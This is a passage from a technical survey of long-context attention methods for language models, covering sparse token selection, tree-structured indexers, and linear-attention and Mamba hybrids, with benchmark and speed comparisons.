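| 1 in 8 | −0.7 | −0.4 |
| 1 in 16 | −1.4 | −5.6 |
| 1 in 32 | −8.6 | −29.8 |

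The losses in the table are within the margin of error down to one layer in eight. At one in 32, the model loses 29.8 points on LongBench v2 but only 2.7 on the original LongBench, an older set of tests. A developer who checked only the older set could have missed most of the damage. Training the model to work with the shared selections reduced the LongBench v2 loss to 5.2 points.

The training method may let the indexer keep missing some useful tokens. Once selection is on, both DeepSeek-AI and MiniMax compare the indexer with the main attention only on the tokens the indexer has selected. If the indexer overlooks a useful token, the comparison excludes that token and gives no direct signal to raise its score.

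Even with a perfect indexer, selection can fail if the evidence is spread thinly over the text. Suppose the model has to decide which of two words occurs more often in 100,000 tokens, and all the tokens matter equally. The top 2,048 hold only about 2% of the total attention weight. A random sample of that size would give a fair estimate, but the indexer picks the highest-scoring tokens instead. The model would have to gather the evidence over many steps, for example by counting in its written reasoning.

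MiniMax's converted model shows a weak sign of this. After further training on long texts, it scored 1.35 points below the dense model on finding the most frequent words in 128,000 tokens, and 2.1 points below it on ranking and using many retrieved passages. It scored 2.24 points above the dense model on finding several specific facts. These differences are small and may be partly chance, but the lower scores are on the tasks where one would expect them. V4's heavily compressed layers may help with those tasks, since they attend to a summary of the whole text at every step.

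Longer reasoning gives the model more chances both to miss a relevant token and to recover it. A chain of 30,000 tokens involves about 1.8 million selections across V3.2's 61 layers. A token that one layer misses stays in the cache, where another layer or a later step can still select it, whereas a sliding window deletes it permanently. V3.2-Speciale, a variant that DeepSeek-AI trained to reason at greater length, reached gold-medal level on the problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Sparse selection is therefore compatible with very strong mathematical reasoning, although a dense version might have needed fewer tokens or solved more problems.

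## Finding the relevant tokens without scanning all of them

An indexer reduces the computation attention needs, but for every new token it still searches the whole text, and in very long texts this search takes most of the time. In *Latent Sparse Attention* (2026), Kubicek, Caciolai and colleagues measured one sparse layer of GLM-5.3-Flash, an open model whose indexer scores one key for every four tokens. At 10 million tokens, the indexer took 98% of the layer's prefill time. If the search took no time, the layer would be 58 times as fast in prefill and 8.9 times as fast in decode.

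The problem starts at much shorter lengths. Zan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LongCat Sparse Attention*, timed one layer with DeepSeek Sparse Attention during decode:

| Tokens in the text | Indexer | Attention to 2,048 tokens | Indexer's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4K | 0.034 ms | 0.097 ms | 26% |
| 64K | 0.078 ms | 0.097 ms | 45% |
| 128K | 0.154 ms | 0.100 ms | 61% |
| 1,024K | 0.930 ms | 0.102 ms | 90% |

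Based on FLOP counts, the indexer should start taking longer than the attention at about 35,000 tokens, but here it did so at about 100,000. The attention was slower than expected because the hardware read the scattered tokens at only about 4.5% of its peak bandwidth. For whole models, *AttentionIndex* reports that selection took 53% to 58% of all prefill time at one million tokens in DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GLM-5.3, even with compressed keys and selections shared between layers.

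### Searching a tree of summaries

A two-stage search avoids scoring most of the tokens. Zan and colleagues group consecutive tokens into pages, score a summary of each page, and then score individual tokens only in the best pages. With n tokens, pages of P tokens and M selected pages, each query needs about n/P + MP scores. For one million tokens, pages of 128 tokens and 64 selected pages, that is about 16,000 scores instead of a million. But n/P still grows with the text, so the total number of scores over a chain of reasoning remains quadratic in its length.

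*Subquadratic Attention with a Hierarchical Tree-Structured Indexer* (Lufkin, Dawes and colleagues, 2026) introduces Zyphra Hierarchical Attention, which also summarises the summaries. It builds a tree in which each node covers a chunk of consecutive nodes on the level below. The method scores the top nodes against the query and keeps the smallest set that holds at least a fraction p of the estimated attention weight (top-p selection). It then scores only the children of those nodes, and repeats the process down to the tokens.

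Suppose a text has 64 tokens, each chunk has four members and p is 0.8. The shares below are made up.

| Level | Candidates scored | Estimated shares of the weight | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of 16 tokens | 4 | 0.70, 0.15, 0.10, 0.05 | 2 |
| Summaries of 4 tokens | 8 | 0.62, 0.20 and six of 0.03 | 2 |
| Tokens | 8 | | 8 |

The query makes 20 comparisons instead of 64. If it kept two nodes on every level, each fourfold increase in length would add eight comparisons, and a text of 1,048,576 tokens would need 76. Real queries need far more nodes. *Recursive Sparse Attention* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses chunks of 16 and keeps 256 nodes per level. For a text of the same length, a query scores at most 4,096 entries on each of three levels, or 12,288 in total, about one for every 85 tokens.

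The search fails if a summary hides a relevant token, and a plain average often does. Suppose the four keys in a chunk have scores of 8, 0, 0 and 0. Their combined weight before normalisation is e⁸ + 3, or about 2,984. The average score of 2 would suggest 4 × e², or about 30, so the query would probably skip the chunk. Lufkin and colleagues instead store several summaries per chunk, each a weighted average of the keys for a different learned "reference query". They estimate the chunk's weight with

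log(weight) ≈ maxᵣ (q · k̂ᵣ / √d + b̂ᵣ),

where k̂ᵣ is the averaged key for reference query r, b̂ᵣ is an offset and d is the number of entries in a key. The true value is a convex function of the query q, and each term in brackets is a flat plane that touches it from below at one reference query. More reference queries therefore bring the estimate closer to the true value.

Only these reference queries need training. Lufkin and colleagues added them to Qwen3.6-35B-A3B using one billion tokens and left the original model unchanged. With 16 reference queries and a six-level tree, the converted model matched dense attention within noise on reasoning and programming tests. On RULER, it scored 93.3%, compared with 96.0% for dense attention, while reading 1% to 6% of the cache.

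However, every level loses some of the weight. In the example above, the kept nodes hold 85% of the weight on the first level and 82% of the remainder on the second, so about 70% reaches the tokens. With L levels, the guaranteed share is about p^L. When Lufkin and colleagues set p to 0.7 in a six-level tree, which guarantees about 12%, accuracy on the 2026 AIME fell to 44.0%, compared with 93.1% for dense attention. Raising p for deeper trees would prevent this loss, but the query would then keep nearly all the nodes near the top, and the quadratic growth would return.

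### How many tokens matter

Whether a good compromise exists depends on how many of the tokens in a long text are relevant to each query. Lufkin and colleagues ran Qwen3.6-35B-A3B with dense attention on six fiction books and counted how many tokens were needed to account for a fraction p of the attention weight. For every p below 1 that they tested, this number grew more slowly than the text's length n, roughly as a power of n. If it grew as the square root of n, total attention work would grow as n^1.5. Ten times the computation would then allow a chain of reasoning 4.6 times as long, compared with 3.2 times under quadratic growth.

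The measurements stop at about 256,000 tokens. Nemotron-3.5-Lightning, which doesn't explicitly encode position in its attention, showed the pattern less clearly than other models and lost more retrieval accuracy after conversion.

Different queries also need different tokens. Lufkin and colleagues took a text of 261,548 tokens and combined the sets of tokens that its latest queries needed. As they included more queries, the combined set grew towards the whole earlier text. Nearly every token therefore matters to some later query, so a server can't safely delete the ones the current query doesn't need.

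The number of tokens a query needs also varies with the task. In contexts of about 64,000 tokens, 90% of a head's attention weight typically fell in 2.3% of the 16-token chunks on RULER, 11.7% on SWE-bench Verified (a set of real software bugs to fix) and 15.0% in fiction. Those shares are roughly 1,500, 7,500 and 9,600 tokens. A fixed budget of 2,048 tokens would cover those chunks on RULER but not on the other two, so RULER is a comparatively easy test for sparse attention.

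### Grouping similar keys

Neighbouring tokens may have little in common, which makes them hard to summarise together. Several methods therefore group keys by similarity, so that the centre of each group resembles all its members.

Kubicek and colleagues first shorten each key to 64 numbers with a learned matrix and merge every four neighbouring keys. After every 512 tokens, the software sorts those tokens into 64 buckets of about eight each. For each new query, it scores the centre of every bucket and reads the tokens in the highest-scoring buckets, up to 2,048 or 4,096 in total. It also reads the first four tokens and the last 512, which include any it has not yet sorted. The researchers trained the matrices on 352 million tokens to imitate the original model's attention.

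*LongCat Recall Sparse Attention* (Zhang, Xiao and Zhang, 2026) focuses on keeping such an index up to date as the text grows. The software divides the text into consecutive stretches and indexes each separately, so it never has to regroup older keys. Within a stretch, it forms groups of eight keys that point in similar directions and stores eight groups together as a page. Each page gets the score of its best group, so the 56 keys in the other groups can't lower the score of a page that contains a relevant key. The ordinary indexer then scores the tokens in the selected pages, along with the first tokens, the most recent ones and any that are not yet in the index. The server can build the index for a new stretch while the model continues with its next layers.

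With one centre for every eight keys, both searches still grow in proportion to the text's length. Kubicek and colleagues also tested a tree of buckets, in which the number of centres compared with each query grows only logarithmically with that length.

### Measured and modelled speedups

The published speedups use different baselines, and some come from a model of the hardware instead of a running program.

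| Method | Tokens | Compared with | Speedup | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat Recall, key selection only | 1,024K | DeepSeek's indexer | 4.7 | Measured |
| LongCat Recall, selection and attention | 1,024K | Full attention | 35.6 | Measured |
| Latent Sparse Attention, one layer | 10M | GLM-5.3-Flash's own sparse attention | 22.7 in prefill, 4.6 in decode | Measured |
| Latent Sparse Attention, one layer | 10M | Full attention in Qwen-3.8-27B | 72.4 in prefill, 42.5 in decode | Measured |
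| Latent Sparse Attention, whole model | 10M | GLM-5.3-Flash's own sparse attention | 2.2 to first token, 2.1 in decode | Measured |
| Recursive Sparse Attention, whole model | 524K | Full attention | 3.2 in prefill, 3.8 in decode | Measured |
| Zyphra Hierarchical Attention, one layer | 1 billion | Full attention | 373–417 in decode | Modelled |
| Zyphra Hierarchical Attention, one layer | 1 billion | MiniMax Sparse Attention | 52–58 in decode | Modelled |

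Even with the same two methods, the speedup depends on how the operator runs the baseline. When Kubicek and colleagues divided GLM-5.3-Flash among the GPUs differently, their speedup in time to first token at 10 million tokens rose from 2.2× to 5.8×. Their own method took about 200 seconds in one arrangement and 220 in the other, so the speedup rose mainly because the baseline was slower.

The gains are small for reasoning at current lengths. With Kubicek and colleagues' flat search, decoding a single request on H200 GPUs ranged from 13% slower to 6% faster at 512,000 and one million tokens. Wang and colleagues' full tree made decoding 1.1 times as fast as a two-level version did at 131,000 tokens, and 1.9 times as fast at two million. A deeper search would therefore save little time on a chain of 384,000 tokens, the limit in DeepSeek-AI's longest tests. It could matter more for agents with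 histories of several million tokens.

The modelled figures for Zyphra's design need more caution. In the model, the design overtakes full attention at about 48,000 tokens and MiniMax's method at about 480,000. These figures assume one reference query per tree and a p of 0.75, but the main accuracy results used 16 reference queries and a p of up to 0.95. Lufkin and colleagues report good accuracy at the lower settings with two levels, but at a billion tokens the modelled design uses five. The guaranteed share of the weight would then be only about 24%, and nobody has tested accuracy at that length.

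Some evidence suggests that trees lose accuracy in very long texts. On RULER at 10 million tokens, GLM-5.3-Flash scored 55.8 with Kubicek and colleagues' tree and 66.8 with their flat search. On Qwen-3.8-27B, the two searches performed similarly, and the flat search scored slightly higher than full attention (63.9 versus 59.9). The worst-case theorems don't settle whether trees lose accuracy, because they have little bearing on ordinary text.

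### The claims about SubQ

The company Subquadratic makes the stronger claim that its SubQ-1.1-Small model selects, retrieves and attends to tokens in time proportional to the length of the text (Ramirez, Whedon and colleagues, *SubQ-1.1-Small Technical Report*). The model's successor, Savant, came out on 2 December 2026. According to *Introducing SubQ Savant, an Ultra-Long Context Reasoning Model* (2026), it accepts four million tokens, uses the same amount of computation for every token and scores 92.6% on RULER at that length.

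The company has published results but not the method, which Ramirez and colleagues call "outside the scope of this report". Outsiders therefore can't check how a query finds the right tokens without a scan, though the published figures allow a partial check. At one million tokens, the model needs 64.5 times fewer attention FLOPs than dense attention, and at 12 million it attends to 0.13% of token pairs. Both figures imply that each query reads about 16,000 tokens.

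The speed figures are less consistent. The report says that dense attention in one layer takes 252 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs for one million tokens, and that FlashAttention-2 runs in 54 seconds on an H100. These figures imply a speed almost five times the chip's 16-bit peak, so they can't describe the same calculation. The 54 seconds is plausible, because a layer as wide as one in Llama 3.1 70B would take about that long. SubQ's layer took 0.97 seconds, so it was 56 times as fast. But FlashAttention-2 reaches only about 35% of an H100's peak speed, so SubQ's advantage over a dense program running at that peak would be about 20-fold.

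Savant's figures suggest that computation grows almost, but not exactly, linearly with the number of tokens. The company reports 23 times fewer FLOPs than dense attention at 128,000 tokens and 575 times fewer at four million. The length grows 31-fold between those points but the reduction grows only 25-fold, so computation per token seems to rise by up to a quarter. The time to the first token rises 4.4 times, from 10.28 seconds at one million tokens to 45.00 at four million, whereas purely quadratic work would take 16 times as long.

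Near-linear timing doesn't prove that an algorithm is linear. Kubicek and colleagues' flat search is quadratic, but its constant factor is so small that the time to first token in GLM-5.3-Flash rose only about 12-fold from 1 million to 10 million tokens. Savant's times would fit a linear method, but also a quadratic one whose search has a small enough constant factor.

The best-known accuracy result for SubQ 1.1 Small is also weak evidence, because a method can find a single planted fact and still do badly on other long-context tasks. The model found the fact in 49 of 50 tests (98%) at 12 million tokens. In Wang and colleagues' tests at one million tokens, an older method called InfLLM scored 100% on the easiest single-fact task but averaged only 25.7% across all 13 RULER tasks. Savant's score of 92.6% on all 13 tasks would be much more convincing if outsiders could reproduce it.

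Outside testing so far covers little of this. *Introducing SubQ 1.1 Small* (2026), the company's announcement of the earlier model, says that the data company Appen independently verified the model's benchmark results. This supports the reported scores but gives no information about the hidden mechanism or Savant. In May, the evaluation company LayerLens announced that it would test SubQ's retrieval at different depths, its use of information from long inputs and its general abilities. LayerLens had apparently published no results by early December.

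Anyone can now run such a test because Savant has a public interface. Subquadratic's *SubQ Savant* page lists a price of $0.10 per million input tokens, so a four-million-token prompt costs $0.40. Running 20 such prompts for each of the 13 RULER tasks would cost about $104 for input.

### Checking a claim of subquadratic attention

A developer may call a method subquadratic when only one part of it is. The claim should cover both the search for relevant tokens and the attention that follows, in both prefill and decode. Kubicek and colleagues' tree meets this standard in prefill, but they used the flat search for decoding because it was faster for a single request.

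A faster search doesn't shrink the cache. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the cache of a model with only 4 billion parameters took up 137 GiB at one million tokens. But a tree makes it practical to keep the cache in slower memory. Wang and colleagues kept the tokens in the server's ordinary memory and the summaries on the GPU, and copied at most 576 MiB per step. This let them decode at 8.35 milliseconds per token with some of the tokens cached on the GPU.

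Finally, accuracy and speed should be measured with the same settings and lengths. The table applies these checks to the methods above. The RULER scores come from different models, so they can't be used to rank the methods.

| Method | Search per new token | Storage | Speed evidence | Accuracy evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent Sparse Attention, flat | Linear | Linear | Prefill and decode measured to 10M | RULER 66.8 at 10M on GLM-5.3-Flash |
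| Latent Sparse Attention, tree | Logarithmic in prefill, linear in decode | Linear | Prefill measured to 10M | RULER 55.8 at 10M on GLM-5.3-Flash |
| Recursive Sparse Attention | Logarithmic | Linear | Prefill and decode measured to 2M | RULER 49.3 at 2M, after training at 32K |
| Zyphra Hierarchical Attention | Sublinear if p is well chosen | Linear | Modelled only | Tested up to 256K |
| SubQ Savant | Constant, according to the company | Linear, according to the company | Company's times to first token up to 4M | Company's RULER score of 92.6 at 4M |

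## Replacing the growing cache with a fixed-size state

A tree of summaries reduces the computation needed for the search, but the server still has to store every token. Linear attention replaces the growing cache with a matrix of fixed size. It adds each new token to the matrix and then discards the token's key and value, so token 1,000,000 takes no more memory or arithmetic than token 10,000. However, the model can no longer look up one particular earlier token.

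### From softmax to a running matrix

For the query of token t, softmax attention computes

oₜ = Σ exp(qₜ · kᵢ / √d) vᵢ / Σ exp(qₜ · kᵢ / √d),

where both sums run over all tokens up to t. The exponential can't be split into a part for the query and a part for the key, so the software has to compute it for every pair. Linear attention replaces it with φ(q) · φ(k), where φ is a simple function applied to the query and the key separately. The query then appears in every term of the upper sum in the same way, and can be moved outside it:

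Σ (φ(qₜ) · φ(kᵢ)) vᵢ = [Σ φ(kᵢ) vᵢᵀ]ᵀ φ(qₜ)

The sum in square brackets contains no query, so the model can keep it as a running total. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A State-Transition Framework for Efficient LLM Reasoning*, point out that linear attention can work well even without φ and the denominator. This leaves two short formulas:

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + kₜvₜᵀ

oₜ = Sₜᵀqₜ

The matrix S is the state. The product kvᵀ is a square table in which row i holds the value vector multiplied by the key's i-th entry. Here are two steps with two-dimensional vectors:

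| Token | Key | Value | Added to the rows of S | Rows of S afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (3, 1) | (3, 1) and (0, 0) | (3, 1) and (0, 0) |
| 2 | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 5) | (0, 3) and (0, 4) | (3, 4) and (0, 4) |

After the first token, the query (1, 0) returns (3, 1), exactly the stored value. After the second, it returns (3, 4). The extra (0, 3) is 0.6 times the second token's value, because the two keys have a dot product of 0.6, and keys avoid this interference only when they are at right angles to each other.

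If each key and value has d entries, usually 128, linear attention takes about 2d² FLOPs per head to update the state and another 2d² to read it. Dense attention takes 4d FLOPs per head for each token in the text, so linear attention takes about as much computation as dense attention over d tokens. If all 64 heads in each layer of Llama 3.1 70B used linear attention, they would take 336 million FLOPs per token, or 0.24% of the FLOPs the weights take. The states would occupy 168 MB in 16-bit numbers, as much as the model's current cache for 512 tokens.

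### Forgetting and overwriting

Plain linear attention only ever adds to the state, so old and new associations pile up. The simplest repair is a forgetting gate, a number α between 0 and 1 that shrinks the old state before each addition:

Sₜ = αₜSₜ₋₁ + kₜvₜᵀ

The model computes α from the current token, so it can forget quickly when the topic changes and slowly otherwise. Small differences in α compound over a long chain. If α is 0.99, about 37% of an entry remains after 100 tokens and almost nothing after 1,000. For half of it to remain after 30,000 tokens, α has to average 0.999977.

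A gate weakens everything at once, but a model often needs to replace a single fact. SGLang's *Kimi K3*, a blog post from the developers of a serving program, gives the example of a text in which a man lives in Beijing and later moves to Shanghai. Plain linear attention would return a blend of the two cities. The delta rule first reads what the state already holds under the new key and then writes only the difference:

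Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + βₜkₜ(vₜ − Sₜ₋₁ᵀkₜ)ᵀ

The model also computes β, which sets how much of the old value to replace. Suppose a third token in the example has the key (1, 0) again and the value (7, 2). With plain addition, the query (1, 0) would then return (10, 6). With β = 1, the delta rule reads the old value (3, 4) and writes the difference (4, −2), so the query returns (7, 2). But the correction also changes the values returned for similar keys. Querying with the second token's key returned (1.8, 5.6) before the update and returns (4.2, 4.4) after it, which is further from the correct (0, 5).

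Gated DeltaNet, which Qwen uses, combines the delta rule with one forgetting gate per head. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Kimi Linear*, gave each of the 128 rows of the state its own gate. Their version, Kimi Delta Attention (KDA), updates the state with

Sₜ = (I − βₜkₜkₜᵀ) Diag(αₜ) Sₜ₋₁ + βₜkₜvₜᵀ,

where I is the identity matrix and Diag(αₜ) multiplies each row by its own gate. Some rows can then hold long-lived information while others follow the current sentence. Because older entries have passed through more gates, the state also carries information about order, and the model needs no separate encoding of position.

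### The Mamba models

State-space models reach nearly the same formula from control engineering, where engineers describe a system by a hidden state that changes continuously under an input. For text, the model needs a version that moves in steps. In Mamba-1 and Mamba-2, one step is

hₜ = αₜhₜ₋₁ + ΔₜBₜxₜ, with αₜ = exp(ΔₜAₜ),

and the output is Cₜ · hₜ. B acts as the key, x as the value and C as the query. A is negative, so α lies between 0 and 1. The step size Δ, which depends on the current token, controls both forgetting and writing. A large Δ clears more of the past and gives the current token more weight. Mamba-2 uses a single α per head, which makes it linear attention with a forgetting gate and lets GPUs compute it with fast matrix multiplication. It trains faster than Mamba-1 but is less expressive.

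Lahoti, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mamba-3*, made three changes. First, each step also takes in the previous input:

hₜ = αₜhₜ₋₁ + βₜBₜ₋₁xₜ₋₁ + γₜBₜxₜ

This approximates the continuous system more accurately. In the paper's experiments, combining it with offsets added to B and C made a separate component for mixing neighbouring tokens unnecessary.

The second change uses complex numbers in the state. A gate between 0 and 1 can shrink the state but can't flip its sign. Flipping the sign at every 1 is the simplest way to track whether a list of bits contains an odd number of 1s. A complex gate can flip the sign by rotating the state 180 degrees. Mamba-3 solved arithmetic tasks of this kind almost perfectly, while Mamba-2 did no better than guessing.

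The third change lets the chip do more arithmetic for each byte it moves. During decoding, the chip reads and writes the whole state for every token but does only about 1 FLOP per byte moved, far below the 208 needed to keep a Rubin GPU's arithmetic units busy. Mamba-3 processes several inputs and outputs per step with the same state, so it does up to four times as much arithmetic at a similar decoding speed.

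At 1.5 billion parameters, the full version of Mamba-3 scored 2.2 points higher on average than a Transformer and 1.8 points higher than Gated DeltaNet. It also matched Mamba-2's perplexity with half the state size. These are good results for a small model, but they don't measure long reasoning.

### Training in parallel chunks

In training and prefill, updating the state one token at a time would leave most of the GPU idle. Computing all pairs of tokens at once would be parallel but quadratic. Developers combine the two by cutting the text into chunks. For the queries Q, keys K and values V of one chunk, plain linear attention computes

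O = QS + (QKᵀ ⊙ M)V

S′ = S + KᵀV.

The first term of O uses the state S to account for everything before the chunk. The second compares tokens within the chunk, and the causal mask M sets comparisons with later tokens to zero. S′ is the state passed to the next chunk. With chunks of 64 tokens, a text of 100,000 tokens takes 1,563 sequential state updates instead of 100,000. Each head needs about 82,000 FLOPs per token, compared with an average of 25.6 million for dense attention.

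The delta rule complicates this, because what one token writes depends on what earlier tokens in the same chunk wrote. If S is the state before the chunk, token r writes the corrected value

uᵣ = βᵣ(vᵣ − Sᵀkᵣ − Σ (kᵢ · kᵣ)uᵢ), summed over earlier tokens i in the chunk.

For 64 tokens, this is a set of 64 linear equations, each depending only on the ones before it. The software solves them together, using small matrix operations. Forgetting gates add scaling factors, which can become too large or too small for 16-bit numbers. *Kimi Linear* reports that KDA's restricted form avoids some of the extra work this causes and runs about twice as fast as a more general update rule.

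### How much a fixed state can hold

A state of s bits has at most 2ˢ possible values. Suppose a model reads n random tokens from a vocabulary of V and then has to repeat them from the state alone. There are Vⁿ possible texts, but the model can produce at most 2ˢ different outputs, so it succeeds with a probability of at most 2ˢ/Vⁿ, whatever gates or update rule it uses. Once the text contains more than s bits, this probability quickly falls towards zero.

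Jelassi and colleagues published this argument in 2024 and proved that a two-layer Transformer, by contrast, can copy texts whose length is exponential in the model's size. In their experiments, Transformers learned to copy from far fewer examples than Mamba did. Pretrained Transformers were also much better at looking up a number in a phone book included in the prompt.

A year earlier, Arora and colleagues had trained 17 language models to find out why gated convolutions, another low-compute alternative to attention, predicted text less well. They traced 82% of the gap to weaker recall of information mentioned earlier in the text. On that task, an attention model with 70 million parameters beat a gated-convolution model with 1.4 billion.

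For large models, the bound in bits is very loose. The hypothetical 168 MB state for Llama 3.1 70B has 1.3 billion bits, enough in principle for 78 million random tokens from Qwen3's vocabulary. Interference sets in much earlier. A head with 128-entry keys can have at most 128 keys at right angles to one another. If plain linear attention stores N values under random keys of length 1, the interference is about √(N/128) times as large as the value being read. The two are about equal at N = 128, and the interference is about 15 times as large at N = 30,000. Different heads can store different things, but each must still limit what it writes and keeps.

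Later update rules use the same space better. *Kimi Linear* tested two-layer models on reversing a random text, recalling values stored under several keys, and tracking 64 stacks of items, with texts of 256 to 2,048 tokens. KDA was the most accurate at every length. It learned the first two tasks much faster than Gated DeltaNet, and Mamba-2 failed all three. These tests show that KDA uses a limited memory better, but the texts are too short to show whether that memory is large enough for long chains of reasoning.

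Measurements of a trained model suggest that most of its memory is short-lived. *Systolic Linear Attention* (2026) estimated how long each row of the state in the Kimi Linear base model retains information, measured as the number of tokens after which about 37% of an entry remains. The median was about one token. Retention was at most 180 tokens for 95% of the rows and exceeded 8,000 tokens for only 0.6%.

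### Why hybrids remain quadratic

Hybrid models keep some dense-attention layers for exact recall and use a fixed-size state in the others. Most recent designs have about three fixed-state layers for each dense one:

| Model | Fixed-state layers | Dense layers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi Linear | 20 KDA | 7 | 2.9 to 1 |
| Kimi K3 | 69 KDA | 24 | 2.9 to 1 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 45 Gated DeltaNet | 15 | 3 to 1 |
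| Nemotron 3 Nano | 23 Mamba-2 | 6 | 3.8 to 1 |
| Zamba2 7B | 68 Mamba-2 | 13 | 5.2 to 1 |
| MiniMax-M1 | 70 linear attention | 10 | 7 to 1 |

The layouts also differ in other ways. For example, Zamba2's attention layers share their weights, according to *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026).

With L layers, attention width a and one dense layer in four, attention over a chain of n tokens takes

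2(L/4)an² + (3L/4)cn

A linear layer uses a fixed number of FLOPs, c, per token. The dense layers keep the total quadratic, at about a quarter of the original compute for long chains, as in the earlier example with sliding windows in 60 of Llama's 80 layers. The table shows the figures for Llama 3.1 70B with plain linear attention in those 60 layers instead.

| Chain length | Attention, compared with all dense | Whole model, compared with all dense |
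|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 44% | 99% |
| 10,000 | 27% | 94% |
| 100,000 | 25% | 64% |
| 1,000,000 | 25% | 32% |

By the square-root rule, the same amount of attention arithmetic is enough for a chain twice as long. Lufkin and colleagues make the same objection to hybrids in general, that at sufficient length the few dense layers account for most of the work. The cache also shrinks to about a quarter of its size, from 33 GB to 8.2 GB at 100,000 tokens, though the states add 126 MB. This memory saving is a larger benefit than the saved arithmetic for decoding, which is usually limited by memory.

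Experiments on the best ratio support keeping a substantial minority of dense layers. *Kimi Linear* trained otherwise identical small models with the same amount of computation:

| KDA layers per dense layer | Validation perplexity |
|---|---|
| None (all dense) | 5.77 |
| 1 | 5.66 |
| 3 | 5.65 |
| 7 | 5.70 |
| 15 | 5.82 |

The differences between ratios of 1, 3 and 7 linear layers per dense layer are small, so the main reason to choose 3 over 1 is that it uses less memory and computation. *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention* (2025) tested ratios from 3 to 24 as well as purely linear models. General language ability hardly depended on the ratio, but recall improved with more dense layers, and the paper recommends three to six linear layers for each dense one. A developer who looked only at general benchmarks could therefore remove too many dense layers.

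### From MiniMax-M1 to the Nemotron and Kimi hybrids

MiniMax-M1, released in June 2025, was an early large hybrid built for long reasoning. It has 456 billion parameters, of which 45.9 billion are active. MiniMax reported that the model used about 25% as many FLOPs as DeepSeek-R1 to generate 100,000 tokens.

The published dimensions make this saving plausible. At a length of 100,000 tokens, M1 needs 1.25 × 10¹¹ FLOPs for the next token, counting its weights and its ten layers of dense attention. R1 needs 5.7 × 10¹¹ if it uses rebuilt keys and values, so M1 takes 22% as many FLOPs for that token and 33% as many over the whole chain. Linear attention accounts for only part of the difference. With dense attention in all 80 layers, M1 would need 3.5 × 10¹¹ FLOPs for that token, still well below R1, which has 128 heads per layer with larger keys. MiniMax dropped the design in its next generation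 of models after finding weaknesses in multi-step reasoning.

Other developers continued with hybrids. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano, from December 2025, has about 30 billion parameters, and NVIDIA reported up to 3.3 times the throughput of the similarly sized Qwen3-30B-A3B. The two models differ in more than their attention, so this gain can't be attributed to the Mamba layers alone.

*Kimi Linear* offers a cleaner comparison. Moonshot AI, the company behind the Kimi models, trained three versions of a model with 48 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, on the same 1.4 trillion tokens. One version used dense latent attention throughout, one was a hybrid with Gated DeltaNet, and one was a hybrid with KDA. A fourth version added the usual position encoding to the dense layers of the KDA hybrid. All the long-text tests used 128,000 tokens of context.

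| Test | Dense | Gated DeltaNet hybrid | KDA hybrid | KDA hybrid with position encoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RULER | 81.3 | 80.5 | 84.3 | 78.8 |
| MRCR (finding one of several similar passages) | 22.6 | 23.9 | 29.6 | 22.0 |
| LongBench v2 | 36.1 | 32.6 | 35.0 | 35.4 |
| Frames | 60.5 | 58.7 | 58.8 | 59.9 |
| Average of eight long-text scores | 52.2 | 51.2 | 54.5 | 51.8 |

The KDA hybrid had the highest average score, but it fell slightly below the dense model when its dense layers used position encoding (last column). Much of the gain may therefore come from how the model handles position rather than from KDA itself. On AIME 2025, the KDA hybrid scored 21.3 and the dense model 20.6, and the hybrid's accuracy rose faster during reinforcement learning on maths problems.

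The paper reports six times the decoding speed at one million tokens when each server uses the freed memory for larger batches, with the time per token falling from 11.48 to 1.84 milliseconds. For a single user, decoding was 2.2 times as fast and prefill 2.9 times. The single-user decoding figure fits a simple estimate of the data read per token. The latent cache for one million tokens takes up about 31 GB in 27 dense layers and 8 GB in seven, and the active weights add 6 GB in both cases, so the total falls by a factor of 2.6.

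Moonshot AI applied the design on a much larger scale in Kimi K3, whose weights it released in July 2026. The model card lists 2.8 trillion parameters, 104 billion of them active, and a context of about one million tokens. According to SGLang, the 69 KDA layers need a fixed 54 MB per request on each of eight GPUs, while the dense layers need about 27 kB per token. The 54 MB is each GPU's share of the states, with 96 heads per layer and a 128 × 128 state of 32-bit numbers per head. Latent attention in those 69 layers would need more memory after about 680 tokens. At one million tokens, SGLang puts the model's cache at 27 GB per GPU, compared with about 105 GB if every layer used latent attention.

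A fixed state makes it harder to reuse a stored prompt, because each new token overwrites the state. SGLang therefore keeps read-only copies of the KDA state at certain points and gives every request its own copy to modify. One copy takes as much memory as about 2,000 tokens in the dense layers, so saving a copy every 2,000 tokens would double the memory needed to store a text. Kimi (2026) nevertheless reports that more than 90% of input in coding work comes from its cache, and charges a tenth of the normal price for cached input.

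Kimi K3 scored 74.7 on AA-LCR, the test of reasoning over long documents, compared with 73.7 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 70.0 for Claude Fable 5. On most of the coding and office tasks Moonshot AI reported, at least one of those two models did better. A hybrid can therefore reason over long texts nearly as well as the best models of mid-2026, although without a dense K3 for comparison, we can't tell how much the KDA layers reduce accuracy.

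The successor, K3.1 Pro, also changes the 24 dense layers that still scan the whole text. Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* describes how it replaces them with DeepSeek Sparse Attention. The only quadratic part left is the indexer's scan, which runs in about a quarter of the layers.

### Whether reasoning needs exact recall

A model writes its own chain of reasoning, unlike a phone book, so it can repeat information it will need later. Zhang and colleagues, in their paper on state transitions, argue that each step of a chain contains many words but little information that later steps use, mostly its conclusion. They converted existing models so that each token uses exact attention over the prompt and the current step, and reads all earlier steps from a linear-attention state. When a step ends, the software deletes its keys and values. They report faster reasoning and better accuracy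 across seven benchmarks. The method also corrects steps that deviate from the chain's general direction, so the gain in accuracy may not come from the state.

Repeating 500 tokens of intermediate results every 5,000 tokens makes a chain of reasoning only 10% longer. This repetition lets the model work around the limit on what its fixed-size state can hold, as long as the facts it needs at any one time fit.

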